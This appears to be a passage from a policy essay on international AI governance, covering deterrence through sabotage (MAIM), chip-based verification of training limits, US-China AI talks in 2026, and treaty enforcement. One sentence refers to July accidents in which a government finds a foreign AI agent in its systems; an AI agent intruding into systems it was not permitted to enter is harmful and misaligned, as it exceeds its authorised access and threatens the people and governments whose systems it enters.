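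Under nuclear deterrence, a country that attacks would lose far more than it could gain, whereas sabotage would only make an AI project fail. Researchers at RAND point out that a government which gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys, so it may as well carry on and hope to escape attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow the project, because the government would have to spend money on defending it, and that small attacks could warn of larger ones. Both replies support a delay more than a halt. *Against racing to AGI* likewise predicts that deterrence will slow progress without stopping it for good.

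A state also has to know when to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two mistakes. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and needlessly sabotage it, or they might miss a new training method that needs few chips. The release of DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. Hendrycks and Khoja say that any race to superintelligence carries these risks, with or without their strategy. That is true, but a strategy that relies on early attacks makes a false alarm more dangerous.

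MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that the red lines are unclear and hard to monitor. MAIM's defenders answer that vague threats can work, since the United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response. But ambiguity is less useful if the dangerous activity looks like normal business. When employees use AI for much of their research, a foreign spy can hardly tell when the research becomes fully autonomous.

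Deterrence could also become more violent as security improves. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if developers made their projects very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the only deterrent left would be the threat of missile strikes. Security that protects models from theft would then make war more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that states would accept mutual inspection to avoid this, so that deterrence would help bring about an agreement. It might, but governments that are preparing to sabotage each other's data centres will not readily admit each other's inspectors.

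### What inspectors could check now

Inspectors would start with chips, because developers need thousands of them and few companies can make the best ones. Each government would declare its large data centres and the number of chips in each. Inspectors would compare the declarations with chipmakers' sales records, electricity use, satellite images and intelligence reports.

The lower the limit on training, the harder it is to find a violation. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ calculations needs 32,000 H100 chips, which would draw about 45 megawatts with cooling and other equipment. That is as much power as a town uses, so the run would be difficult to hide. A run of 10²⁴ over the same period needs only 320 chips and about half a megawatt, so it could be done in a warehouse. A strict cap like MIRI's therefore depends on finding chips that companies bought before the agreement, including smuggled ones.

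| Method | What it can establish | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations and chip counts | Who says they have which chips | Possible with existing records, but old and smuggled chips leave gaps |
| Electricity use | Roughly how much computing a site can do | Usable, but difficult where a site mixes old and new chips |
| Joint watch on entrances, with cameras inside | Whether anyone adds, removes or alters chips | Less than two years for the entrances; data centres already have cameras |
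| Visits to randomly chosen racks | Whether anyone has tampered with monitoring equipment | Possible once the owner admits inspectors |
| On-chip mechanisms | Where a chip is, or whether it is training a model | Early development |

The estimate of less than two years comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which cites the American-Soviet arms treaty START as a precedent. Inspectors would have to count chips and also determine whether a data centre is training a new model or running an existing one. The second task is harder, and Scher and colleagues think it would at first require continuous physical access to the chips.

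On-chip mechanisms that report a chip's location or keep a tamper-proof record of its work could make such visits rarer. But an owner could refuse to install the necessary software, and nobody can force an update on a chip they cannot find. Both sides would also have to trust the mechanism, and China would hardly rely on one designed by an American company, while the United States would doubt one from Huawei. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that its H20 chip contained hidden tracking features.

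Soviet objections to foreign inspectors held up arms agreements during the Cold War, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). In the early 1970s, the two sides settled for what each could observe from outside, with satellites, seismographs and spies. Outside observation can find a large data centre but can't show what its chips are doing. The same paper suggests limiting visits to the largest sites and to a random sample of chips, which would protect trade secrets. These limited inspections would be enough to check a high cap on training but not MIRI's low one.

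### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI risks, but they are not negotiating limits. IT Brew's *The US, China, and the great AI race* (2024) describes their first formal talks on the subject, held in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

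Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In Washington they agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Before that summit, Trump had said of the technology, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. About a week before the Shenzhen meeting, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency.

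The channel would be useful after an accident like those of July, because a government that finds a foreign AI agent in its systems needs to know quickly whether it is under attack. But the channel depends on the other government knowing about the accident and choosing to report it. It also doesn't let either government check how fast the other's developers are moving.

Bessent said the two presidents also agreed in Shenzhen that people must take part in military decisions made with AI. This is broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government included it in a written statement. At the same gathering, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects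 Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

US export controls on chips complicate the talks. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Washington had tightened them days earlier and that China's Commerce Ministry threatened to retaliate. A US president could offer to relax the controls in return for inspections, unless Congress makes them permanent. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December and that their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

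The United Nations includes nearly every country but has little power over AI. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and others. Neither can inspect a company or bind a state. A separate series of AI summits, which began in Britain in 2023 and moved to New Delhi in February 2026, has produced declarations and voluntary promises. At the Paris summit in 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign even a non-binding text.

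### National and international action compared

| | National rules | International agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours under some existing powers; often years for a new law | Usually years to negotiate, then each member needs its own laws |
| Reach | Companies at home, and foreign ones that want the country's customers or chips | Every member, and outsiders only through pressure |
| Enforceability | Fines, stop orders and prison | Loss of trade, sanctions or sabotage |
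| Durability | A new president or legislature can reverse them | Members can leave, but others may make them pay for it |

Governments can sometimes agree quickly. In 1944, 52 of them negotiated the convention behind today's aviation rules in little more than a month. But none had to give up a lead over a rival by signing it. An AI agreement would require the United States to give up its lead, so the US government would probably want verification in place first.

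Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused as well, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. Including one more government would therefore allow a pause about four times as long, and only a wider agreement could extend it further.

Enforcement is the weak point of most treaties. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study which found that treaties have mostly failed to achieve what their members intended, but that those with trade or financial penalties do much better. This favours enforcing an AI agreement through limits on chip sales. The agreement would then depend on the countries that control the chips, and those countries could break it themselves.

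An AI agreement could also collapse faster than a nuclear one. North Korea took more than three years after leaving the nuclear treaty to test a bomb. A country that left an AI agreement with 320,000 H100 chips in its data centres could complete a training run of 10²⁶ calculations in nine days. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips, which would prevent this but would also end the use of existing models that they want to preserve. The remaining members would have to decide in advance how to respond, because nine days is too short to negotiate sanctions.
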